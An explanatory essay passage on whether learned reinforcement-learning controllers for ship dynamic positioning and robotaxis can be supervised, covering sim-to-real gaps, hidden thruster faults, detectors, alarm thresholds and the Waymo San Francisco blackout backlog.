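*Dynamic Positioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a master's thesis written in Norway with the classification society DNV GL (now DNV), applied this method to DP. Its network converts the desired position and heading directly into a command for each thruster, so it replaces both the controller and the thrust allocation step. It was trained on a "digital twin", a detailed simulator of one vessel. The reward was highest when position and heading were both on target. In a 2021 journal paper with the same title, the reward also favours small thruster outputs.

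Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Distilled End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give the details for a simulated underwater robot with eight thrusters. The network's observations include the distance and direction to the target, the robot's angles and speeds, and its own last commands. Its output is eight numbers between −1 and 1, one per thruster. The main reward for position is

5 × e^(−20 × error in metres)

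This reward is 5 on target, 0.68 at 10 centimetres away and 0.0002 at half a metre. Far from the target, good and bad commands earn almost the same reward, so the researchers add another for moving in the right direction. Other terms favour low energy use and smooth commands.

The simulator ran 4,096 robots at once for up to a billion steps of 0.016 seconds, or about 185 days of station keeping. Each trial changed the robot and the sea, varying the robot's mass by up to 20% either way and the average current from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. Engineers use this method, called domain randomisation, because no simulator matches a real vehicle exactly. They train on a range of vehicles and hope that the real one falls inside it. In simulated currents, the robot's final position error was 42.7% of its error under a conventional controller.

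### From the simulator to the water

The thesis compared its network with a conventional controller, using two methods of thrust allocation. In simulated calm conditions, the network held position more accurately, used less energy and caused less wear. In a steady current, accuracy was similar and the network used the most energy. Its accuracy stayed acceptable in a rougher sea than any it had trained on. The researchers then tried it on *ReVolt*, a 3-metre model ship, where it held position about as well as in the simulator, despite trouble with the bow propeller.

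The 2021 paper also reports simulations and model-scale sea trials, and describes the controller as accurate and energy efficient. But Wen and colleagues say that it still oscillated and overshot near the target in a steady current, even though its designers had added an input to reduce lasting errors.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Tracking Control of an Autonomous Surface Vessel*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested a network on a harder task, making a 15-kilogram boat follow a moving target point. They ran the test on the Charles River in Massachusetts, in wind of about 18 kilometres per hour and waves under a foot. They compared the network with a conventional controller from their earlier work, which plans ahead using a model of the boat.

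| | Average error, simulation (m) | Average error, river (m) | Energy index, simulation | Energy index, river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 0.068 | 0.141 | 1.92 | 5.41 |
| Conventional controller | 0.146 | 0.219 | 2.02 | 3.98 |

The learned controller was more accurate than the conventional one both in simulation and on the river. But its error doubled on the river, while the conventional controller's rose by half. The learned controller also used slightly less energy than the conventional one in simulation but 36% more on the river, so the simulation results were a poor basis for choosing it to save fuel.

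Small omissions from a simulator can make a controller trained in it perform worse on the real machine. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a controller to steer a 36-kilogram catamaran towards floating rubbish. When they measured the signals going to the motors, they found that an onboard computer limited how fast the thruster commands could change. A network trained without that limit would learn to steer a boat that responds sooner than the real one. Over 14 kinds of disturbance, the boat ended its runs within centimetres of the target. The main cause of worse performance was an inaccurate model of the thrusters.

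### Few are in service on ships

Bayezit et al. (2023) wrote that the maritime industry still relied on traditional controllers for ship motion and that the use of machine learning in the field was in its infancy. Three years later, Batista and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for autonomous surface vessels as still at an early stage, with little testing on real hardware.

None of the tests above put a learned controller in charge of a crewed ship beside a platform. The vessels weighed between 15 and 257 kilograms, and the people who designed each controller also ran its trials. DNV GL, which certifies ships, supplied the simulator, the model ship and one of the thrust allocation methods in the thesis. That makes the work more credible than a manufacturer's promotional material, but it isn't an independent test. Conventional DP has decades of incident reports from working ships,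 although they are flawed, while evidence about how learned controllers fail has to come from experiments.

### Conditions that the training left out

Distribution shift is the best-known weakness of learned controllers. *CORL-AUV* (2026) shows this in a small underwater vehicle. The researchers trained controllers using three models of the water's drag, then tested them in a tank with an extra 0.907 kilograms on board. They had varied the simulated vehicle enough during training to cover that load. Only the controller trained with the most detailed drag model transferred successfully. Another failed in the tank despite earning a high reward in simulation.

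*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) reports a much larger shift. The simulated robot floats on a flat surface and uses eight thrusters and a spinning wheel for turning to reach a point and stay within 5 centimetres of it. A network trained only with healthy thrusters succeeded in 4.8% of runs when four thrusters were faulty. The task was usually still possible, because a network given exact fault information by the simulator succeeded in 82.4% of runs.

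On a DP ship, the first alarm would probably be the one for leaving position, as in the first section's example. In some jobs the crew couldn't tell that conditions had changed. Batista and colleagues point out that a net filling with rubbish changes a boat's mass and drag, but no sensor measures the load.

Unfamiliar conditions don't always cause trouble, as the thesis's simulation of a rough sea showed. An alarm for "conditions outside training" would therefore sometimes sound when the controller was coping well.

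### Reasonable commands, wrong result

A learned controller can also hold steady away from its target. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) reports that real vehicles rolled to the commanded angle without a lasting error, but settled slightly short of or past the commanded angle when told to pitch steeply. The researchers think this happened because the simulator assumed that the vehicle's weight and buoyancy acted along the same line. On a real vehicle, a small misalignment between them produces a steady turning force.

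Suppose a ship's network applies 20 kilonewtons of thrust for each metre of offset, and the current pushes 100 kilonewtons harder than any in its training. The ship will come to rest 5 metres off target, where the added thrust balances the extra force of the current. If the position warning is set at 6 metres, no alarm sounds. The operator sees a steady ship, moderate thrust and a small, persistent offset.

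Conventional DP allows for such a force in its "current" term. Engineers can give a network a similar input, and the 2021 DP controller had one. So good design can reduce this failure if the designers anticipate it.

### Compensation that hides a weak thruster

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also trained a network, called RAFT, to cope with broken thrusters without receiving information about the faults. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and RAFT learns from those estimates. The researchers gave only the critic the true state of every thruster. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so it can work without fault sensors.

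With one faulty thruster, RAFT succeeded in every run. Its final error was 0.055 centimetres when that thruster was at full strength and 0.059 centimetres when it was dead, so an operator watching the robot's position could not have noticed the loss, even though the robot had one fewer thruster to cope with the next fault. With four faulty thrusters, RAFT succeeded in 70.2% of runs, and in 52.2% when all four were completely dead.

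A gradual loss would be harder to spot. In a hypothetical example, a ship needs 60 kilonewtons from one thruster to hold its position, and no other thruster can help. The thruster can produce 100 kilonewtons when new.

| Most it can still produce (kN) | Command needed | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | Holds position |
| 90 | 67% | Holds position |
| 70 | 86% | Holds position |
| 60 | 100% | Holds position with nothing in reserve |
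| 50 | 100%, the limit | Drifts, 10 kN short |

The ship stays on target until the thruster has lost 40% of its strength. A fouled propeller may turn at exactly the commanded speed while pushing less water, so an alarm that compares commanded and actual speed would not sound either. The first alarm might be for a thruster at its limit, followed by the position alarm. If the ship weighs 5,000 tonnes, the 10-kilonewton shortfall in thrust would let it drift 10 metres in about 100 seconds, ignoring water resistance.

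Conventional controllers also hide this kind of loss, because the "current" term compensates for it. With either type of controller, the useful clue is effort. During the *ReVolt* trial, the network compensated for the bow propeller and stayed accurate, but the ship oscillated more and used substantially more energy. A program that compared each command with the usual one for that wind could warn the crew at 86%, when there was still time to leave.

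### Changes after retraining

Engineers may retrain a network to improve it, and the new version can behave differently in situations nobody tested. Training involves random choices, so even repeating it with the same settings gives a different network. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained RAFT three times, changing only the random starting number. With one thruster stuck fully open, the three networks' final errors averaged 0.107 centimetres, but their median was below 0.08. The worst network must therefore have averaged at least 0.16 centimetres, more than twice the error of either of the others. A millimetre is harmless here, but the difference between networks might matter on a ship, and tests with healthy thrusters would not reveal it.

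Changing the training algorithm can have a larger effect. Wen and colleagues tried a second algorithm with the same reward and observations, and in several test runs the vehicle lost control and drifted to the edge of the simulated area.

Comparisons between training methods are also less certain when each method is run only once. *FinsSim* (2026) compares three simulators by having a real underwater vehicle hold eight target positions for a minute each. The simulator calibrated against the real vehicle produced the best match. But all the training used a single random seed, so some of the difference between the controllers could be luck.

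A controller that keeps learning while in use can learn from a faulty sensor or noisy readings. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Tracking Control of USVs in Varying Operational Conditions* (Martinsen, Lekkas and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller for *ReVolt* that starts from the standard equations of ship motion and keeps adjusting their parameters as the vessel sails. It tracked a square with 5-metre sides well, including in tests on the water. The researchers limit how far some of the parameters can move, and describe checking the safety of such a controller as an open problem.

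The operator gets no alarm for any of this. The only visible sign that a network has been retrained may be a new version number. When the controller learns at sea, even the version number may not change, and a crew's experience from last month could mislead them.

### Do failure signatures really disappear?

Conventional software, like a learned controller, can fail with every component intact. No part was broken on the supply vessel that rejected good references in a train of waves, or on the one whose DP system reset its position to zero after two quick commands. In both cases the crew could see the ship going the wrong way, as they could with a learned controller. A learned controller's failure would therefore have at least this signature, although people who worry about such controllers sometimes argue that it would have none.

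The manufacturer traced the position reset to a particular sequence of key presses, so it could correct the fault and describe the sequence to other crews. An engineer investigating a learned network might replay the inputs and get the same bad command, but would find no faulty line of code to correct. The failure analysis lists "poor commands in a long swell from the side" only if somebody already knows about the problem, and crews have no drill for a failure that isn't listed.

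*Constraint-Unified MPC for Over-Actuated Surface Vehicles with Post-Detection Fault Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a conventional controller that copes with lost thrusters. In trials on Lake Zürich, researchers cut the command to one or two of a boat's thrusters, and the controller redistributed the work once an outside signal identified which had failed. That signal could also be shown on an operator's screen, whereas RAFT neither needs nor produces one.

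RAFT may not identify the fault internally either. It could use its memory to accumulate evidence of what has failed, but a version without memory still succeeded in 66.4% of runs with four faults. Most of its skill seems to come from commands that work reasonably well whichever thruster is broken. Human operators do something similar when they withdraw the ship without diagnosing the fault.

The strong claim is wrong for a network that has stopped learning, because given the same inputs and history, it will normally fail the same way again. The pitch error was consistent, so an operator could learn to expect it. Batista and colleagues chose their 14 kinds of disturbance to find such weaknesses. Failures can therefore have signatures, but engineers have to discover them by testing the whole vessel. A list of signatures may be out of date after the next retraining, and if the controller learns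 as it sails, the list could be out of date the same day.

### Asking the network to explain itself

One way to recover a signature is to add a network whose output a person can read. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained one to estimate each thruster's condition from the robot's last 32 observations, giving a list of 16 numbers. When the controller also used this estimate, its success rate with four faults was 11 percentage points below RAFT's. An engineer could probably avoid the lower success rate by showing the estimate to the operator without feeding it to the controller.

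Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, made a readable copy of a network that docks a simulated ship. The copy sorts situations using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ship is closer than some distance, and then applies a weighted sum. If the sum for a sideways thruster contains +30 for distance from the berth, −15 for sideways speed and +5 for heading, the sizes add up to 50, so the copy attributes 60% of the decision to distance, 30% to speed, which pulls the other way, and 10% to heading.

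The network controls the ship while the copy runs beside it. Over 1,000 simulated dockings, the copy's command for the sideways thruster differed from the network's by an average of 9 kilonewtons, out of a range of 100, and its commands for the main thrusters differed by 14 to 16, out of 170. The copy also has 681 different sums, too many for anyone to keep in mind. An operator could learn from the copy that the network was reacting mainly to a false distance, which would be very useful. But the copy imitates the network's mistakes too, so agreement between them doesn't mean the command is right.

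### Disagreement and distance

Designers can also look for signs that a network is operating in conditions unlike those it was trained on. They might train five networks on the same task from different random starts and compare their commands. In familiar weather, the five might command 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43 kilonewtons from one thruster. In an unfamiliar swell, they might command 10, 30, 40, 65 and 80. The average rises only from 41 to 45, so the thrust display looks normal, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 28, and a detector could raise an alarm when it sees that increase.

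This works when training didn't settle the answer and the networks give different ones, but it fails when they all learned the same error. All the controllers in that study had the pitch error because they were trained in a simulator with the same false assumption, so five of them would have agreed closely on the wrong angle.

A second kind of detector measures how far present conditions are from the training data. If the training seas had an average wave height of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average period of 8 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, a sea of 3 metres and 12 seconds is 2 standard deviations from the average in height and 2.7 in period. The overall distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.3. A better version also accounts for how height and period vary together, so it can flag an unusual combination of two ordinary values.

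Distance detectors can only use what the ship measures. A position sensor does not measure the extra load used in the tank test, so a detector would have had to infer it from how the vehicle moved. As the rough-sea result shows, a large distance means that nobody has tested the controller in those conditions, but the controller may still work there.

### Where to set the alarm

Each of these detectors produces a score, and somebody has to decide what score should sound an alarm. A common method uses only normal runs, which is convenient because failures are rare. The engineers record the highest score in each of, say, 200 normal runs and sort them from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the score at position

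(200 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 190.95, rounded up to 191

so the alarm sounds when a new run exceeds the 191st smallest score. If the new run is just like the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 201 possible places among them. Ten of those places lie above the threshold, and 10 / 201 is just under 5%.

The calculation assumes that new runs resemble the 200 calibration runs. If the engineers collected all of those in summer, an ordinary winter day might set off the alarm much more often than 5% of the time. The true false-alarm rate also depends by chance on which 200 runs they collected, and would usually be between 2% and 8%. The engineers also need new calibration runs after every retraining, because the retrained network will produce different scores.

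This method does not show how many real failures the detector will catch, because even a detector that produced random numbers could meet the 5% target.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means on a bridge

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still produce many alarms. If a detector checks the controller once a minute and raises a false alarm in 1% of its 1,440 daily checks, the crew gets about 14 false alarms a day. That might seem tolerable, since the process industry's target of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day.

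If the controller fails once in 30 days, the crew will hear roughly 432 false alarms from the detector for each failure. AIChE considers a false-alarm rate of 25% enough to make operators stop relying on a system, and here the rate is over 99%. Even if the detector sounds in 90% of checks during a real failure, by Bayes' rule one alarm raises the probability that the controller has failed from about 0.002% to only 0.2%. That is far below the 20% at which an operator with a lot to lose might take over. An alarm is therefore a good reason to check the ship's position and thrust, but not to take over with the joystick.

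The detector makes one check a minute, or 10,080 a week, so limiting it to one false alarm a week means a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,080. The calibration method would then need at least 10,079 normal checks. A ship collects that many in a week, but conditions change little from one minute to the next, and the week might include only two or three kinds of weather.

Checking more often gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. With one check a second and the same 1% false-alarm rate, there would be 864 false alarms a day. Yet one check a minute is too slow for a drive-off that starts 30 metres from a platform, where the earlier example left 24 seconds to apply braking thrust. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes some false alarms, but it delays the warning, and the crew may not have that time.

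### Testing a detector

A fair test of a detector would report how many failures it caught, how often it was wrong and how much warning it gave. Researchers have to cause the failures themselves to know when each one began. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez did this by breaking thrusters a quarter of the way through each run. With four faults, RAFT's success rate was 70.2% when the thrusters were broken from the start and 64.7% when they broke mid-run. The success rate of a network that used a sliding record of recent observations fell further, from 64.4% to 49.2%. The researchers think this network needed time to collect evidence of the new fault. A detector that relies on recent history would also be weakest just after something broke.

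The Lake Zürich trials allowed for delay more simply, by sending the controller the signal that identified the failed thruster about two seconds after the failure. A real detector might take longer or identify the wrong thruster, so the trials are evidence of how the controller behaves when it receives correct information after a short delay.

Staging failures on a ship is expensive, so there won't be many to test a detector on. If it caught 18 out of 20, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test would also include only failures that somebody had thought of. To see how the detector handles failures its designers didn't anticipate, the engineers could keep one kind of failure secret from them and use it only in the final test.

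## Whether people can supervise learned controllers when calls for help bunch together

Even if a detector catches every failure, someone has to respond. An officer on a ship's bridge supervises one controller, but remote staff at driverless car companies answer questions from many vehicles. Whether they can keep up depends on how many vehicles need help in the same few minutes. Learned controllers are still rare on ships, so the best real example comes from driverless cars in San Francisco.

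### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service there. Its driving software, which relies heavily on machine learning, treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" team that answers these requests.

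Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the San Francisco blackout, says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it says they worked in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told city supervisors that the cars had coped early in the blackout but that requests overloaded the system as evening came. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

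Waymo's account does not give the number of cars that stalled. The best figures are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that repeats numbers Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on without manual retrieval, which leaves up to 64 stops that required it. Waymo has kept the length of the stops confidential, so a car that eventually drove on may have blocked the road for three minutes or for an hour.

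Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The fire department's records list three. In the worst of these, an ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., met a stalled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

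If the cars were at fault, it was for requesting help too often. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

A Waymo that has asked for confirmation waits for an answer, so it stands in the road when staff are overloaded, whereas a DP controller keeps working until somebody takes over, so an overloaded operator leaves its errors uncorrected. Waiting is safer when standing still is safe, which is usually true for one car but was not true for hundreds of cars in a city with an emergency.

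Waymo promised to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also reported changes to the driving system, more training for hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not disclose how many cars each remote operator handles or when it would have more capacity. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether the next big outage would go better.

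If the cars request help less often, people also check fewer of their decisions. This may be acceptable, since 7,000 crossings suggest that the software can usually manage a dark junction alone. Confirming that would require knowing how often remote staff told a car to wait, which Waymo's account does not include.

### Why enough staff on average is not enough

Suppose a company runs 600 cars that together send 5 requests for help a minute. Each request takes a minute to answer, so an average of 5 people would be busy at a time, and the company employs 8. If the requests are independent, this staffing seems ample, since the standard formulas of queueing theory predict that about one in six requests will have to wait and that the average wait will be about 3 seconds.

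Suppose the power fails and requests jump to 20 a minute for ten minutes. Eight people can answer 8 a minute, so the backlog grows by 12 a minute. Requests then fall back to 5 a minute, and the backlog shrinks by 3 a minute.

| Minutes since the power failed | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 15 |
| 30 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

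The backlog from a ten-minute burst of requests takes another 40 minutes to clear. The burst adds only 150 requests to the 7,200 the company expects in a day. This raises the average from 5 a minute to 5.1, which a manager looking at daily averages would hardly notice.

When one cause affects hundreds of cars, their requests for help are not independent. A planner who assumed they were would also dismiss the possibility of a burst. If independent requests averaged 5 a minute, 20 or more would arrive in the same minute about once in five and a half years, and ten such minutes in a row would practically never happen. To keep up with the burst, the company would need at least 20 people, and on an ordinary day three quarters of them would be idle.

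The slow recovery in the example may help explain why, in the real outage, the city received most of its reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., even though Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Suspending a service stops new trips but does not clear the cars that are already stuck. Evening traffic and darkness may also have contributed.

The example is optimistic in some ways. If each answer took two minutes because the situation was confusing, 8 people could answer only 4 requests a minute, and a queue would form even at the normal rate. Stalled cars can also hold up others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some Waymos were blocking others, and that remote help which treats each car separately may not clear such a jam. Helping a car at the back does not get it moving until the one in front moves.

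Answering urgent requests first helps a good deal. If 10 of the 120 waiting cars are blocking ambulances, 8 people can deal with those 10 in a minute or two instead of leaving some waiting for 15 minutes. But they have to know which cars those are, and in San Francisco the dispatchers who could have told them were on hold.

A shore centre that supervised several ships would have the same problem. A storm or satellite interference can affect every ship in an area, and ships that run the same network will make the same errors in the same swell. If five ships call one supervisor at once and each needs three minutes of help, the fifth waits 12 minutes, whereas the earlier drive-off example left an operator about 24 seconds. False alarms would take up staff time even on a quiet day. The detector that produced 14 false alarms a day on one ship would produce one about every two minutes across 50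 ships.

### An alert that made people intervene less

Remote staff can also add to their own workload by stepping in when a vehicle would have resolved the problem itself. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied how a display affects this by asking 24 people to watch simulated fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 automated vehicles for 15 minutes each. Each vehicle was shown as a video of a drive around Coventry. Participants had to spot any stuck vehicle and assign it to another operator, who would supposedly take over.

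When a vehicle stopped, the screen showed how long it had been stationary and a short reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". After 10 seconds, the border of the vehicle's picture turned amber. In each 15-minute trial, the researchers left out the amber border for one vehicle's last stop. Half of these stops appeared to need help, and the other half were harmless delays that participants should have ignored.

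People intervened more often without the alert, both in the harmless stops (p = 0.002) and in the ones that seemed to need help (p = 0.004), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems without it. The alert therefore reduced both unnecessary interventions and those the researchers wanted people to make. The paper shows the intervention rates only in a graph, without figures, so it is hard to say whether preventing the unnecessary interventions outweighed losing the wanted ones.

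The instructions said an amber border meant the stop was probably temporary, so it is not surprising that amber reassured people. Its absence may also have worried them. Someone who has seen the border turn amber after 10 seconds all afternoon could reasonably think that a vehicle stationary for 50 seconds with no amber border has a fault. A comparison group that never saw the amber border would have made it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

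The text messages seem to have mattered more than the colour. When a vehicle sent a request for help, participants helped 92% of the time, and when it sent none, they left it alone 94% of the time. That works well if vehicles can detect when they need help. A learned controller that settles 5 metres off target, like the one in an earlier example, may send no request, and people who behaved like these participants would usually leave it alone.

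More information might prevent many needless interventions without discouraging useful ones. Over half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle.

The experiment did not include a surge of requests. Each vehicle made a stop that seemed to need help about once every ten minutes, or roughly one every 67 seconds across nine vehicles. These stops had separate causes. Participants also only had to pass each vehicle on, which takes much less time than helping it.

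### Teaching operators how the controller goes wrong

Operators might intervene sooner and make fewer unnecessary interventions if they knew how the controller normally behaves. After an accident at an air separation plant in Nanjing, Yang, Shao and colleagues built a training program for this purpose, described in *Shadow operator* (2023).

In the accident, an engineer recalibrated an important sensor so that it read about 2.6% too low, and the control algorithm acted on the false reading. The operators on duty did not understand the algorithm's unusual moves and left it on until a purity reading fell below 97% and set off an alarm. They then took over, but their manual control was slow and the reading fell below 92%, the level at which production has to stop. The upset lasted six hours. The operators intervened too late and then handled the plant badly, so giving them more authority would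 not have been enough.

The algorithm was a model predictive controller, which calculates how the plant would respond to possible moves and chooses the best ones. Engineers had fitted its model of the plant to data but had written the rule for choosing moves themselves, so the controller was model-based rather than learned.

The "shadow operator" uses a similar algorithm to teach trainees. It first demonstrates a change in oxygen production, then shares the work with the trainee, gives advice on request and takes over if the trainee gets into difficulty. In the final mode, "troublemaker", it deliberately makes wrong decisions, and the trainee must decide whether to keep trusting it.

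Yang and colleagues compared a trainee taught by the program with one taught by the plant's chief operator. Over the last six of 27 examinations of manual skill, the trainee taught by the program averaged 91.7 points out of 100, and the other averaged 85.3. The algorithm then made wrong decisions in three tasks, and the trainee taught by the program took over earlier. Even so, the shortest delay between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds, because the plant reacts slowly and a bad decision takes time to show.

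These results come from two people, one in each group, so the difference could easily be between the individuals rather than the groups. The researchers say they need more participants. The algorithm also went wrong in all three tasks, so a trainee who took over at the first odd movement would have done well. Nobody measured how often either trainee would have interrupted a controller that was working properly.

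The idea may still be useful for learned controllers, since a person can practise with a network before supervising it. But the trainee needs to practise with the version in service, because a retrained network may behave differently. The method also depends on the operator watching one controller closely, which someone answering a queue of requests can't do. The tasks did not include an alarm flood, and operators aimed to take over before the plant's alarm system sounded.

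### Explanations, advice and sorting the alerts

Researchers have proposed several aids for operators who have too much to look at. Of the three described here, only the advice system has been tried on people during an alarm flood.

The first of these aids explains what a learned controller is doing. An earlier section described a readable copy of a network that docks a simulated ship. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) presents a smaller and more accurate copy. The best version uses 312 sums instead of 681, and its commands for the main thrusters differ from the network's by 3 to 4 kilonewtons on average instead of 14 to 16.

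A developer can study how each of nine measurements affects each of five commands, but seafarers have little time and many other things to watch, so the display designed for them has only four bars. These show how much the network's decision depended on distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading.

This simplification loses information an operator might need, because the method produces a single bar by adding up the sizes of the effects on all the commands and ignoring their signs. If distance accounts for +30% of one thruster's command and −30% of another's, the bar shows 60%, and the operator learns that distance mattered but not which way it pushed the ship. The researchers also warn that operators could misread a high bar for speed as meaning that the ship is going fast, when it means that speed influenced the decision. All the work took place in simulation, and the researchers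 say that seafarers still need to evaluate the display, so it is unknown whether the display would help anyone decide to take over, with or without a flood of alarms.

The second aid recommends actions to operators. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested it on the simulated formaldehyde plant used in the alarm-design experiments (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 2024). A probability model built from expert knowledge finds the likely fault and selects a procedure. A network trained by reinforcement learning then suggests an exact setting, such as a cooling-water flow rate. As a simple check on the network, the system shows this setting only if it falls within a range given by the probability model.

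The paper reports on 47 people, about half of whom had the network's advice. Those with the advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and had fewer alarms than those without it. But about as many of them recovered the plant, and their overall performance was lower. They reported less workload and also less awareness of the situation, although the paper's abstract says that awareness increased. Abbas and colleagues observed that people with the advice had difficulty recovering the plant and following the network's numbers precisely during the alarm flood.

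These results do not establish that advice makes people worse. The paper mostly compares the two groups' averages over all the scenarios, and it reports no tests of whether the differences could be due to chance. It also defines overall performance in two ways, by recovery time and by how correctly people stabilised the plant. The first definition is hard to reconcile with a group that recovered faster but performed worse. The two groups appear to be two of the four in the earlier alarm-design work, so the study is probably not independent evidence. In that earlier work, the advice detectably sped up the switch to manual only in the milder scenarios. Both analyses suggest that the advice helps most when the operator is least busy.

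Abbas and colleagues also propose a second statistical model that would predict from the operator's actions and the alarms whether that person was about to fail. It would then suggest letting the system carry out some steps itself. This would move authority from the person to the machine when the alarms were worst. The advice system seemed least helpful during the alarm flood, so it would need much better evidence before anyone gave it that role.

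The third aid changes which alerts reach the operator. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes it for a submarine, where a sailor with other duties would also watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Software would analyse each alert and then handle it alone, ask the sailor to check one step, ask for a full review, or, if the submarine could communicate, send it to experts on shore.

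The choice would depend on the risk and on how busy the sailor was. The system estimates the sailor's workload from the submarine's situation rather than measuring it directly. It counts the load as high when, for example, the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. When the load is high, the system sends the sailor fewer low-value alerts. When the submarine is communicating, and therefore more open to attack, the system lowers its threshold for calling the sailor.

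Keeping workload and danger separate is sensible, because an operator can be very busy when the risk of an attack is low. On a DP ship, though, the two would often rise together, because a gale that keeps the bridge busy also makes a controller failure more likely and more serious. There would then be reasons both to hide alerts and to show them. The proposal would therefore depend on judging each alert's importance, which is difficult for the same reasons that made fixed alarm priorities risky.

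Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system on operators. Their central claim is that the submarine's situation predicts how well a person reviews alerts, which they call a hypothesis. They propose logging every alert the software handles alone and regularly sending the operator some of them to review, so that the operator does not start approving everything. This is a good safeguard, but each review uses some of the attention the system is meant to save.

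### Can supervision be made to work?

On a hopeful reading, most of these problems have ordinary solutions. Waymo's remote system worked in smaller outages and for the first hours of this one, and nearly all the stalled cars eventually drove on without being towed or moved by hand. The queue would have been shorter if the cars had asked for help less often and staff had answered urgent calls first. In the example, cutting requests during the outage from 20 a minute to 8 would have stopped the backlog from growing. Training and advice at least made some people act faster, and a better display could prevent many needless interventions.

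On a pessimistic reading, supervision works on ordinary days, when people rarely need it, and fails when one event creates many problems at once. The hotline failed in June and again in December. The advice system seemed to help least in the flood, and the amber alert discouraged useful interventions along with useless ones. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of accidents in which 40% of human errors were failures to act, 31% were late actions, and 24% were actions that made things worse. If that pattern is typical, overloading staff is a serious danger because it makes them act even later.

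The evidence so far favors the pessimistic view of surges, because no study here shows people successfully supervising learned controllers through one. But one bad outage and a handful of small experiments can't show that good preparation would also fail. San Francisco has asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city. An exercise could send staff hundreds of requests in ten minutes and record how long each request waited, which would be more informative than an average response time.

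Ships would need similar tests before companies rely on remote supervision. The IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, but it is not mandatory, so it cannot by itself require a company to staff a remote control centre for its busiest ten minutes. However many people a centre employs, a ship will sometimes have to wait for help. If the longest likely wait is 15 minutes, the ship's backup controller must be able to hold position or move clear without help for at least that long, in the same weather that made the other ships call at once.
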